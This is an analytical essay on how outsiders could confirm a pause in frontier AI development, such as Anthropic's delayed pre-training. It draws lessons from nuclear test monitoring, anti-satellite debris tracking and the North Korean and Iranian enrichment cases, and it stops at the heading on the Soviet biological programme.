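# Which pauses in AI development can outsiders confirm?

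## What would outsiders have to see to know that an AI activity has stopped?

A pause in AI development is a declared, temporary stop to a named activity, such as training new models or building data centres. A company can declare one, a legislature can impose one, or states can agree on one. In every case, people outside the paused organisation have to decide whether to believe it. A rival company considering its own pause wants to know that it will not be pausing alone, and a government wants to know that another state is not using the time to pull ahead. Outsiders who can observe the stop themselves need little trust in whoever declared it.

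How much outsiders can observe depends on which activity stops. AI development ranges from making chips to asking a finished model to write code, and some of these activities leave far larger traces than others.

### How companies make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Training one takes specialised processors that few companies can produce. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that making the latest chips requires a particular kind of lithography machine, which the company ASML makes. An inspector could estimate the upper limit of a chip factory's output by counting those machines or measuring the factory's floor area.

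A developer or cloud company then installs thousands of the chips in a data centre, a building with a large power supply and industrial cooling, and wires them together so that they can run a single computation.

The first such computation is pre-training, in which a program runs through a very large body of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. By a rough estimate, one Nvidia H100, a chip often used as the unit of computing capacity, would need about 800 years to do that much work, and ten thousand of them would need about a month.

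Post-training then makes the model more capable or better behaved, often using the same chips. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The company can now run the model, which engineers call inference, and its own staff usually get it first. They use it to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. This happens at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), attributed the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A pause may therefore need to cover internal use. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic has since said that it will wait 14 days before using a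 new frontier model in research on more capable successors, with safety work exempt.

The last step is release, when the company opens the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

AI development runs from making chips to releasing models, and a stop at one end may take years to affect the other. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would go on training models until they wore out. A company that releases nothing may still be training models at full speed.

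### Why confirmation matters now

On 28 July 2026, many employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a pause. The signatories, who later numbered more than 1,200, included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes considerable disagreement among them. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having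 a plan to panicking.

The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists President Donald Trump's pushback, commercial competition and the race with China among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

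The most recent pause is a limited one, in which Anthropic put off pre-training its next model. Amodei (2026) announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also called pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by then.

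### Four tests for a sign

A cessation signal is an outward change that follows when an activity stops, that outsiders can observe, and that is hard to produce while the activity continues. For underground nuclear tests, the change was an absence of tell-tale shocks on distant seismometers. Any candidate for an AI activity has to face four questions:

1. Reliability: does the change appear whenever the activity stops?
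2. Rarity: how seldom does it appear while the activity continues?
3. Speed: how soon after the stop can outsiders see it?
4. Restart time: how long would the paused activity need to return to its former level?

Anthropic's delay is a good case to try these on because so little of it is visible. The company's data centres can keep drawing power and giving off heat after pre-training stops, because the chips can run other work. A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished one round of pre-training and would spend the six weeks on post-training anyway, as part of its ordinary cycle. A data centre that switched from one to the other could look much the same from above. So a fall in power use is an unreliable sign of a halt in pre-training, even if it is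 a good sign that a whole site has shut down.

A gap between product releases is weak evidence of a pause, because gaps also occur when development has not stopped. By Amodei's account, which Tech Trenches cites, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, so the lack of a general release in those four months did not show that the company had nothing to release. Products can also keep coming out while other work is paused. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. It says it would otherwise have begun pre-training its next model that month, but someone judging by products alone would have guessed that nothing had been delayed.

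The shorter the pause, the sooner outsiders need evidence of it. Trade statistics or company accounts that appear three months late would arrive well after a six-week pause had ended. They might still help outsiders check whether a company had told the truth, which affects whether anyone believes it next time, but they wouldn't help a rival that has to decide this month whether to hold back.

How long a confirmation stays valid depends on how quickly the developer could restart. A developer that keeps its chips, data and staff can resume a halted computation quickly, perhaps within hours, but one that has sold its chips cannot. If outsiders check a site once a week and the work takes a day to restart, the operator could stop for each check and still work for most of the week. If restarting takes a year, weekly checks are more than enough, and even a breach that goes unnoticed for a month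 gains the operator little.

Outsiders' evidence for the Anthropic delay is mostly documents. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that nobody outside will see the day when pre-training begins. The same post reports that on 26 October Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus. A false statement there carries legal risk, and the blogger concludes that the company probably did postpone something. That seems right, although the filing doesn't show what the chips are doing in the meantime. Another commenter on the forum post, Jacob Young, expected that an employee would speak up if the company were secretly racing ahead despite the announcement. That may be so, but employees' silence is informative only if they would know of a breach and could report it safely.

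Outsiders would also need a definition of what the pause covers, which sensors cannot provide. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, according to UA.News, which cites the footnotes to Amodei's essay. An observer who managed to detect a training job in December would therefore still have to know how large a job the pause rules out. "Pacing" makes the problem worse, because Amodei says explicitly that the word does not mean halting training, and outsiders would not see anything end if progress only slowed.

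### What outsiders can use without permission

The existing means of observation need no consent from the party being observed. They are satellites, seismic and other sensors, public records, trade data, press reports, intelligence and ordinary use of a product. A new verification regime would consist of inspections, registries and monitoring equipment, which the parties would have to negotiate and install.

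In a 2024 survey, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten methods for checking compliance with an international AI agreement into three classes, which fit this distinction fairly well. They based the survey on a reading of the literature and informal interviews with experts, and offered it as a first step.

| Class in Wasil and colleagues | Methods | What it requires | Some ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
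| National technical means (unilateral) | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Little or no access | Underground sites, heat pumped into a large body of water, shell companies, locally made or older chips |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The suspected state's approval | Concealed hardware, doctored logs, work at an unregistered organisation |
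| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | Rules on how manufacturers build advanced chips | Altered firmware, false locations, sophisticated distributed training |

The unilateral methods mostly detect large physical facilities. Commercial satellites can resolve objects smaller than a metre, and infrared images can show the heat of a large computing site inside a plain building. Analysts can also use a site's energy use to roughly estimate the FLOP performed there. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates may catch only large violations, and that unilateral methods in general are poor at detecting violations in software or violations that someone is determined to hide.

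Outsiders would in most cases have to enter a data centre to learn what its computers are running. Inspectors could match the identifiers on chips against a declared inventory, read records of training runs and interview staff. But they would probably need chips that keep activity logs to tell an unauthorised training run from permitted work. Chip-based reporting would go further and have the chip itself send an alert when someone uses it in a forbidden way. The nearest precedent is a line of Nvidia graphics processors whose firmware and drivers could detect that the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to let in outside evaluators, though thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that laboratories have so far given them less than the promised "employee-like" access.

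The three classes do not correspond exactly to whether a method needs consent. Whistleblowing counts as a unilateral method, for example, but the protections and rewards that would encourage it often require new laws. The survey barely covers release because it deals with unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, and leaves the unauthorised use of finished models to later research.

A larger difference is that all ten methods look for violations. Anyone confirming a pause has to reason from a search that finds nothing or a site where signs of activity stop. The strength of that evidence is a question of probability.

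### A worked example

Suppose outsiders are watching a declared site, meaning a facility whose existence and purpose they know. One week, the cooling units stop and the heat fades from infrared images. How confident should the outsiders be that AI work there has stopped?

Bayes' rule gives the answer once they supply three numbers. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Say that the observers began undecided, with a probability of 50% that the work had stopped. Say that a site goes dark 95% of the time if the work there has stopped, and 2% of the time if it continues, because of a power cut, a repair or a trick with the cooling. The rule divides the probability of "stopped and dark" by the total probability of "dark":

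P(stopped, given dark) = (0.95 × 0.50) / (0.95 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50) = 0.475 / 0.485 ≈ 98%

Darkness is 47.5 times as likely if the work has stopped as if it has not (a ratio of 95 to 2). Seeing it therefore raises the observers' odds that the work has stopped from 1:1 to 47.5:1, or from 50% to 98%.

The 95% measures reliability and the 2% measures rarity, and rarity matters more here. If reliability falls from 95% to 60%, the probability that work has stopped barely changes, to 97%. If the chance of darkness during continued work rises from 2% to 20%, that probability drops to 83%. A sign that a cheat can easily imitate is therefore much weaker evidence than one that honest parties sometimes fail to show.

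But poor reliability harms honest parties. At 60% reliability, four in ten of those who really did stop would have a site that still looked busy and no evidence to defend themselves with.

### Known sites and unknown ones

The 98% applies to one building, but an agreement between states would normally cover the much wider claim that a state has stopped everywhere. The same dark site is far weaker evidence for that claim, because the state may have moved the work to a hidden site, a facility whose existence or purpose it conceals. A state that did this would have every reason to darken the declared site, which would then look the same as an honest state's.

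The calculation now needs three possibilities where it had two. The starting probabilities are again only illustrative.

| Possibility | Before | Chance that the declared site goes dark | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped everywhere | 50% | 95% | 71% |
| Work continues at the declared site | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Work continues at a hidden site only | 20% | 95% | 28% |

The observers' confidence in a complete stop rises from 50% to 71% because they have nearly ruled out open defiance. But the site going dark doesn't help them tell a complete stop from a hidden project, so the odds of a complete stop against a hidden project stay at 5 to 2. The probability of a hidden project therefore rises too, from 20% to 28%.

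More observation of the declared site will not help, because evidence from there, however good, bears on a different question. A second satellite, a power meter at the gate or a resident inspector could remove the last 1% from the middle row, but the first row would still be just under 72%.

Searching the rest of the country would help. Suppose the observers use a method that would find a hidden site 60% of the time if there were one, and they find nothing. Their confidence in a complete stop rises from 71% to 85%. With a method that would succeed 90% of the time, it rises to 95%. A casual search that finds nothing barely changes their confidence, because it would probably have missed a hidden site anyway.

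Confirming that an activity has stopped at known sites is a separate problem from confirming that there are no other sites. At a known site, observers can decide what to measure, compare this month with last month, and ask for a visit if the results are unclear. To support a claim that there are no other sites, they have to search a country's whole territory, and perhaps that of states friendly to it. Wasil and colleagues similarly separate detecting unauthorised data centres from checking that known ones comply.

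Outsiders can look for hidden sites by tracking the resources those sites would consume. If a region imports many more advanced chips than its declared data centres could use, the surplus is unaccounted for. Outsiders can make the same comparison with electricity and money, and a project has to be fairly large to be worth hiding, which makes the gap easier to notice. The evasions in the survey are meant to defeat these comparisons, for example by putting a data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption is hard to pick out, or by buying through a shell company. The count also needs a reliable starting figure. Advanced chips without any tracking mechanism were already in circulation when Wasil and colleagues wrote, so a regime that began by registering new chips would still have to find the old ones.

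## Why could outsiders confirm that weapons tests had stopped?

Anyone checking a pause has to search for hidden sites as well as watch the known ones. For nuclear tests, outsiders could do both with the same instruments, because a large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, wherever it happens. Robert Floyd heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), he reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years after 1945 and fewer than a dozen announced tests in the thirty years since, and he credits verification for the change. The dates only partly support him, since the Soviet Union and the United States both stopped testing before the network existed. But the network lets outsiders see that large tests have not resumed.

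### Stopping, restarting and going underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first stopped testing in November 1958, while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. Only their own statements bound them to this. No inspectors visited, and each side watched for tests with its own seismometers and with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. By early November it had exploded more than fifty bombs, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons (the force of 50 million tonnes of TNT). The United States resumed within two weeks of the first Soviet blast.

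Outsiders could easily detect the new series of tests, but they had no warning of it. A series that large takes months to prepare, and seismometers don't detect the preparations. So although the absence of explosions was good evidence that testing had stopped, it was poor evidence that testing wouldn't resume.

Satellites would give more warning of a test today, though the warning would be ambiguous. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that China has visibly resumed drilling and construction at Lop Nur, its test site. But countries also dig tunnels for experiments that set off no nuclear chain reaction.

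The Geneva negotiators wanted a ban on all tests but could not agree on how to check the underground ones. Seismologists could mistake a small underground blast for an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet soil. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three at most. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August, needed no inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the tester's territory.

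The testing moved underground. On the usual published counts:

| Country | Underground tests to the end of 1963 | Underground tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 130 | about 680 |
| Soviet Union | 2 | about 490 |

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China didn't join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did very little to slow the development of weapons, because it left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, and testing moved underground. The Nevada site alone hosted 828 underground tests and 100 atmospheric ones between 1951 and 1992, according to Popular Science's *How an underground explosion in Nevada will help the US detect nuclear*. Similarly, an AI pause that covers only the activities outsiders can see would encourage developers to shift to ones they can't.

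Underground testing ended one country at a time. The Soviet Union's last test, on 24 October 1990, set off eight charges with a combined force of 70 kilotons on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026). NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) dates the last American test to 1992 and the last official Chinese one to 1996. France paused in 1992, announced in 1995 that it would test again, and stopped for good in January 1996.

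The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, bans nuclear explosions in every environment. It will take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine still have not. They include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major powers' current halt in testing therefore rests on voluntary national moratoria, much as the first halt did in 1958.

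### How a distant station detects a bomb

The CTBTO's network uses four kinds of sensor. It will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 were certified and running in February, according to Floyd (2026).

Outsiders detect underground tests mainly with seismic stations. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch rock along their line of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce relatively more shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also check the depth of the source, because nobody can place a bomb ten kilometres down.

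*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the standard software detects a signal. The software compares the average strength of the vibration over a short window with the average over a longer one, and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations are arrays of several sensors, and adding their signals reinforces a real wave and partly cancels the noise. Sensitivity rises with the square root of the number of sensors, so sixteen sensors give at most a fourfold gain. The software then combines arrival times from several stations to work out where and when the event happened.

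The other three technologies cover what seismometers handle badly:

- Hydroacoustic stations use underwater microphones. Sound travels so far through one layer of the ocean that eleven stations can cover all the seas.
- Infrasound stations measure tiny changes in air pressure, the very low-pitched sound of an explosion in the atmosphere.
- Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases. They alone can prove that an explosion was nuclear, usually from radioactive xenon that leaks through cracks in the rock.

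Seismic waves from an underground nuclear test reach monitoring stations within minutes. Radioactive xenon has to seep out of the ground and drift downwind, which may take weeks, and sometimes none reaches a station. A station in Japan detected xenon 55 days after North Korea's 2013 test, but no station detected any after its 2009 test.

North Korea's nuclear tests are the only real ones the network has been tried on since 1998. All yields below are outside estimates, which can differ by a factor of two or more for the same test.

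| Test | Approximate yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | under 1 |
| May 2009 | 2–5 |
| February 2013 | 6–16 |
| January 2016 | 7–10 |
| September 2016 | 10–25 |
| September 2017 | 100–250 |

The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Floyd puts its detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The 2006 test was not far above that, and the network was only partly built at the time. North Korea had not signed the treaty and gave no help. But it announced every test and showed no sign of wanting to hide any, so these detections are little evidence of how well the network would do against a government trying to avoid detection.

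### Measuring the size of a test

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Checking a size limit proved much harder than checking whether a test had happened. The US Senate had still not approved the treaty during the Reagan administration, amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recalls in an article collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

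Much of the argument was about rock. Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude, and the relation between them depends on the ground. Two commonly used formulas, with m for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, are:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk (the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan): m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The rock deep under Nevada is hotter than the rock under Semipalatinsk and absorbs more of the seismic wave, so the same explosion produces a smaller magnitude in Nevada. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, right at the limit, registers about magnitude 6.1. An analyst who put 6.1 into the Nevada formula would get well over 400 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the Soviet Union had far exceeded the limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference in rock, but they disagreed for years about how much.

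In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site with instruments close to the blast. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a case of rivals working together on verification. Cooperation helped the two countries settle how to verify the 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests, which finally took effect in 1990. Outsiders could confirm a ban on tests above a detectable size from a distance, but to check a limit on the size of permitted tests they needed access to calibrate their measurements. A pause that allowed AI training up to some number of FLOP would be a limit of this more difficult kind.

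### Muffled explosions and the dispute over June 2020

A tester can also shrink the signal by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity, where the air absorbs part of the shock before it reaches the walls. The United States tried this technique, called decoupling, in a Mississippi salt dome with a test named Sterling, and the Soviet Union tried it too. According to Liang, a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences found that the best result on record, in salt, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, and that a factor of 20 to 40 is more likely in hard rock.

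Muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in an underground cavity is difficult. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton test would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, so the tester would have to remove more than 33,000 cubic metres of rock without raising suspicion. Gas may still escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Thick salt seals better, but not every test site has it. The tester also can't be sure beforehand how much the cavity will muffle the explosion.

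DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had used decoupling to conceal its nuclear testing, had conducted a test on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also repeated an older American charge that Russia carries out small tests that set off a self-sustaining chain reaction, but gave no dates. China denies the accusation, and The Korea Times reports that Russia does too.

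DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw later gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, add that the recording came from the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan and that Yeaw thought it inconsistent with mining or an earthquake. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT for an explosion packed tightly in hard rock. If the explosion was muffled by a cavity in rock, the real yield would be 20 to 40 times larger, or 100 to 200 tonnes, and with the best salt cavity it would approach 400. These estimates are rough because nobody fitted the formula to explosions this small. The American account is therefore possible, but an ordinary chemical blast of 5 tonnes would fit the magnitude just as well.

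Independent evidence has not settled the matter:

- The CTBTO first stated that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later Floyd added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for anyone to judge their cause with confidence from that data alone.
- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal with the strong compressional waves typical of an explosion. It warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the claim.
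- Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They caution that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or left nothing visible.

These sources disagree even about the geology of Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez think the site suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, whereas Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock. By the National Academies' figures, that difference alone could change the estimated yield by a factor of two or three.

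China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an ambassador's rebuttal that relied on the CTBTO's first statement. That statement can't clear China, because the CTBTO's network reliably identifies explosions above 500 tonnes but provides little evidence about whether a smaller or muffled one took place.

More sensitive software can search for signals whose shape matches an earlier event from the same place, which Kitov says lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. When he reprocessed three days of data from the region around Lop Nur, he found 30 candidate events where the CTBTO's published bulletin had one. Analysts have not reviewed the 30, but most fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests they came from mines and other industry. A lower threshold therefore adds many non-nuclear events that analysts have to rule out. The United States is also working on the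 muffling problem. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to learn what a decoupled test looks like (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)).

The treaty's negotiators expected doubtful cases below the threshold and provided for consultations and on-site inspections to resolve them. Neither is available until the treaty takes effect. Inspections would not settle every disagreement, because some are about what counts as a test. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion and that Russia and China may think it permits very small chain reactions. A group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) insisted that every signatory understands the ban to mean zero yield.

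Tests below the detection threshold could still be useful, especially to a country with few past tests to learn from. According to the National Academies study, tests under 100 tonnes would help with safety checks and with simple low-yield bombs, and tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could improve some warhead designs. But no country could hide an explosion anywhere near the size of North Korea's 2017 test. Monitoring limits a cheating country to small tests, and the larger tests that would bring more benefit are also more likely to be detected.

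### Destroyed satellites

A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris in orbit that anyone with a good radar can find. In January 2007 China hit one of its old weather satellites about 850 kilometres up. Trackers have since catalogued more than 3,000 pieces, and many are still in orbit because the air at that height is too thin to bring them down quickly. The test was already international news when the Chinese government confirmed it twelve days later. In November 2021 Russia destroyed a dead Soviet satellite at about 480 kilometres, creating more than 1,500 trackable fragments. The crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

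The US military tracks objects in low orbit as small as about 10 centimetres across and publishes most of their orbits. Private companies run their own radars. The fragments of a broken-up satellite all start from the same point, so analysts can trace their paths backwards to find which satellite it was and when it broke up. Satellites sometimes explode or collide by accident, but a missile launch just before the break-up makes an accident unlikely.

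In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth straight to the target. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9. China and Russia voted against the resolution, which is not binding, and India abstained.

The pledge covers roughly the tests that debris would reveal. As in 1963, governments were willing to give up the part that outsiders could check. A country may still fire the missile at an empty point in space, build and store as many missiles as it likes, or work on lasers, jammers and weapons that approach a satellite from a neighbouring orbit. The pledge also doesn't cover the nuclear anti-satellite weapon that DiNanno accuses Russia of developing for use in orbit. In 2008 the United States shot down a failing satellite with a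 missile-defence interceptor, so a country can keep the ability to destroy satellites without testing a dedicated weapon.

### What made these tests confirmable

A nuclear explosion or a shattered satellite is a discrete event, so one proven case shows that testing has not stopped. Observers don't have to judge whether a continuous activity has fallen to an acceptable level. Weapon designers also usually want several tests, which gives observers several chances to detect one. If a network has only a 50% chance of detecting each test, and those chances are independent, all five tests in a series would go undetected about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A country that had perfected a way to muffle its explosions could hide the whole series, though it would probably have to risk detection in a few tests first.

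The energy or debris also leaves the tester's territory, whether or not the tester wants it to. For nuclear tests, this largely solves the problem of hidden sites, since an explosion at a secret site shakes the ground just as much as one at a declared site. Observers don't need to find a site before they can detect a test there, though they can miss a small explosion at a site they don't know about.

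Outsiders could also detect tests without the tester's consent. A station in Kazakhstan can record a blast in China, and stations around the world recorded North Korea's tests. Many governments did agree to host the CTBTO's stations, and the network took years to negotiate and build. But the United States and the Soviet Union had been monitoring each other's tests for decades before anyone negotiated a common network.

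All of this confirmed only that the tests had stopped. American scientists kept maintaining their weapons with computer simulations and underground experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, and NPR reports that China and Russia are believed to do the same. In AI, the closest equivalent to a test is the public release of a model, which is also a single event that outsiders notice. Most other AI work is more like making plutonium or growing germs for weapons, which can go on inside a building for years without any single event that a distant sensor would detect.

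## Why was it harder to confirm that weapons production had stopped?

Outsiders have found it much harder to check governments' promises to stop making weapons or the materials that go into them. North Korea froze one route to a nuclear bomb in 1994 and then secretly pursued another. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and went on to expand its programme. Several nuclear powers say they no longer produce explosive material for bombs, but after three decades of trying, negotiators have not started work on a treaty that would let others confirm it.

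### The freeze at Yongbyon

A country can make the explosive core of a nuclear weapon from plutonium or enriched uranium. To make plutonium, it runs a reactor, which turns some of the uranium in the fuel into plutonium, and then extracts the plutonium in a chemical plant, a step called reprocessing. To enrich uranium, it raises the share of the easily split isotope uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to around 90%.

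In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze and later dismantle its plutonium production facilities at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. In return it would get fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* lists the frozen facilities as a small reactor, a reprocessing plant, a fuel factory and two larger reactors still under construction.

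Outsiders could check all of these. When the reactor ran, its steam showed up in satellite images. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also kept staff at the site continuously, with seals and cameras on the equipment. When the agreement broke down eight years later, the dispute was about uranium, and nobody claimed that the reactor had secretly run.

The evidence on uranium was much thinner. US intelligence about a secret enrichment programme had built up since 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), but much of it concerned what North Korea was trying to buy. Lewis recounts in *North Korea* that a classified American report of November 2001 concluded that construction of an enrichment plant had begun. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, did not "put much stock" in it and said it dealt only with research. Analysts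 later became convinced that North Korea had a very large programme, mainly because it was trying to buy an unusual amount of special aluminium.

American diplomats confronted North Korea in October 2002 and announced that it had admitted the programme, which North Korea then denied. In November the CIA told Congress that a plant under construction might produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that other officials described the work as still in its "early stages". The United States and its partners stopped supplying the fuel oil, and in December North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, according to the IAEA (2002). The inspectors left on 31 December.

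No one outside North Korea found the plant in the mid-2000s. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that US intelligence was "very confident" that North Korea had once had an enrichment programme but only "moderately confident" that it still did. The uncertainty ended in November 2010, when North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. On all his earlier trips, officials and engineers had denied that any enrichment was going on. The hall was inside Yongbyon, one of the most photographed places in the country. His hosts said they had begun building it in April 2009. Few specialists think a country could build its first such plant in nineteen months, so there was probably an earlier one elsewhere. Many analysts suspect a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, that dates from the early 2000s. Researchers first named it publicly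 in 2018.

People still dispute how far the programme had got by 2002 and what it was for. *Did North Korea Cheat*, a sceptical article, examines whether the Bush administration exaggerated its evidence and blurred the distinction between weapons-grade enrichment and the low enrichment that power reactors need. The 1994 agreement ruled out both, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits low enrichment. The same machines do both, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

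Outsiders also could not work out how much plutonium North Korea had made before the freeze. In May 1994, months before the agreement, the country hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing its history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. US intelligence thought North Korea had enough plutonium for one bomb, possibly two. The unloaded fuel rods stayed in storage at Yongbyon throughout the freeze. After the inspectors left, North Korea reprocessed them, and Hecker reports that the plutonium went into its first nuclear test in 2006.

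### Why a reactor shows and a centrifuge hall does not

The small Yongbyon reactor produces 20 to 25 megawatts of heat, and in a year of steady running it makes about 6 kg of plutonium, roughly one bomb's worth. The heat first left through a cooling tower, whose steam was easy to spot from above. North Korea blew up the tower in 2008, and analysts have since watched for warm water entering the river. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that sensitive instruments can detect downwind.

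A centrifuge is a tall, fast-spinning cylinder that flings the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards in a gas, leaving a little more uranium-235 near the middle. Thousands of machines in sequence repeat the step. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium (about 25 kg) takes around 5,000 of them. At about 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, a plant that makes one bomb's worth a year needs:

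5,000 × 100 kWh = 500,000 kWh a year, or about 57 kilowatts on average

That is less than a large supermarket uses, and about 1/400 of the heat produced by the Yongbyon reactor. Older machines may need two or three times as much power, which would still not stand out on a satellite's infrared image. The gas inside is at lower pressure than the air outside, so a small leak draws air in and releases little uranium.

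Enrichment used to be easier to detect from outside. American plants of the 1940s and 1950s pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, which takes over twenty times as much electricity as using centrifuges, and at their peak the plants drew several gigawatts. Centrifuges replaced this method because they were cheaper to run, and the switch meant that enrichment no longer had heavy electricity use as a strong outward sign.

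Iran's two main enrichment plants show that a government can hide such a building from the public for about two years or more. An exiled opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002, about two years after construction began. The United States, Britain and France revealed the second, inside a mountain at Fordow, on 25 September 2009, four days after Iran had told the IAEA that it existed. Iran said construction began in 2007, but satellite images suggested earlier work. Western intelligence services had known about Fordow for some time before their governments revealed it. Neither plant was enriching uranium when it became public, so emissions from enrichment could not have given it away. The two cases provide little evidence of the longest time a plant can stay secret, because nobody can count the plants that outsiders have never found.

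### The Soviet biological programme

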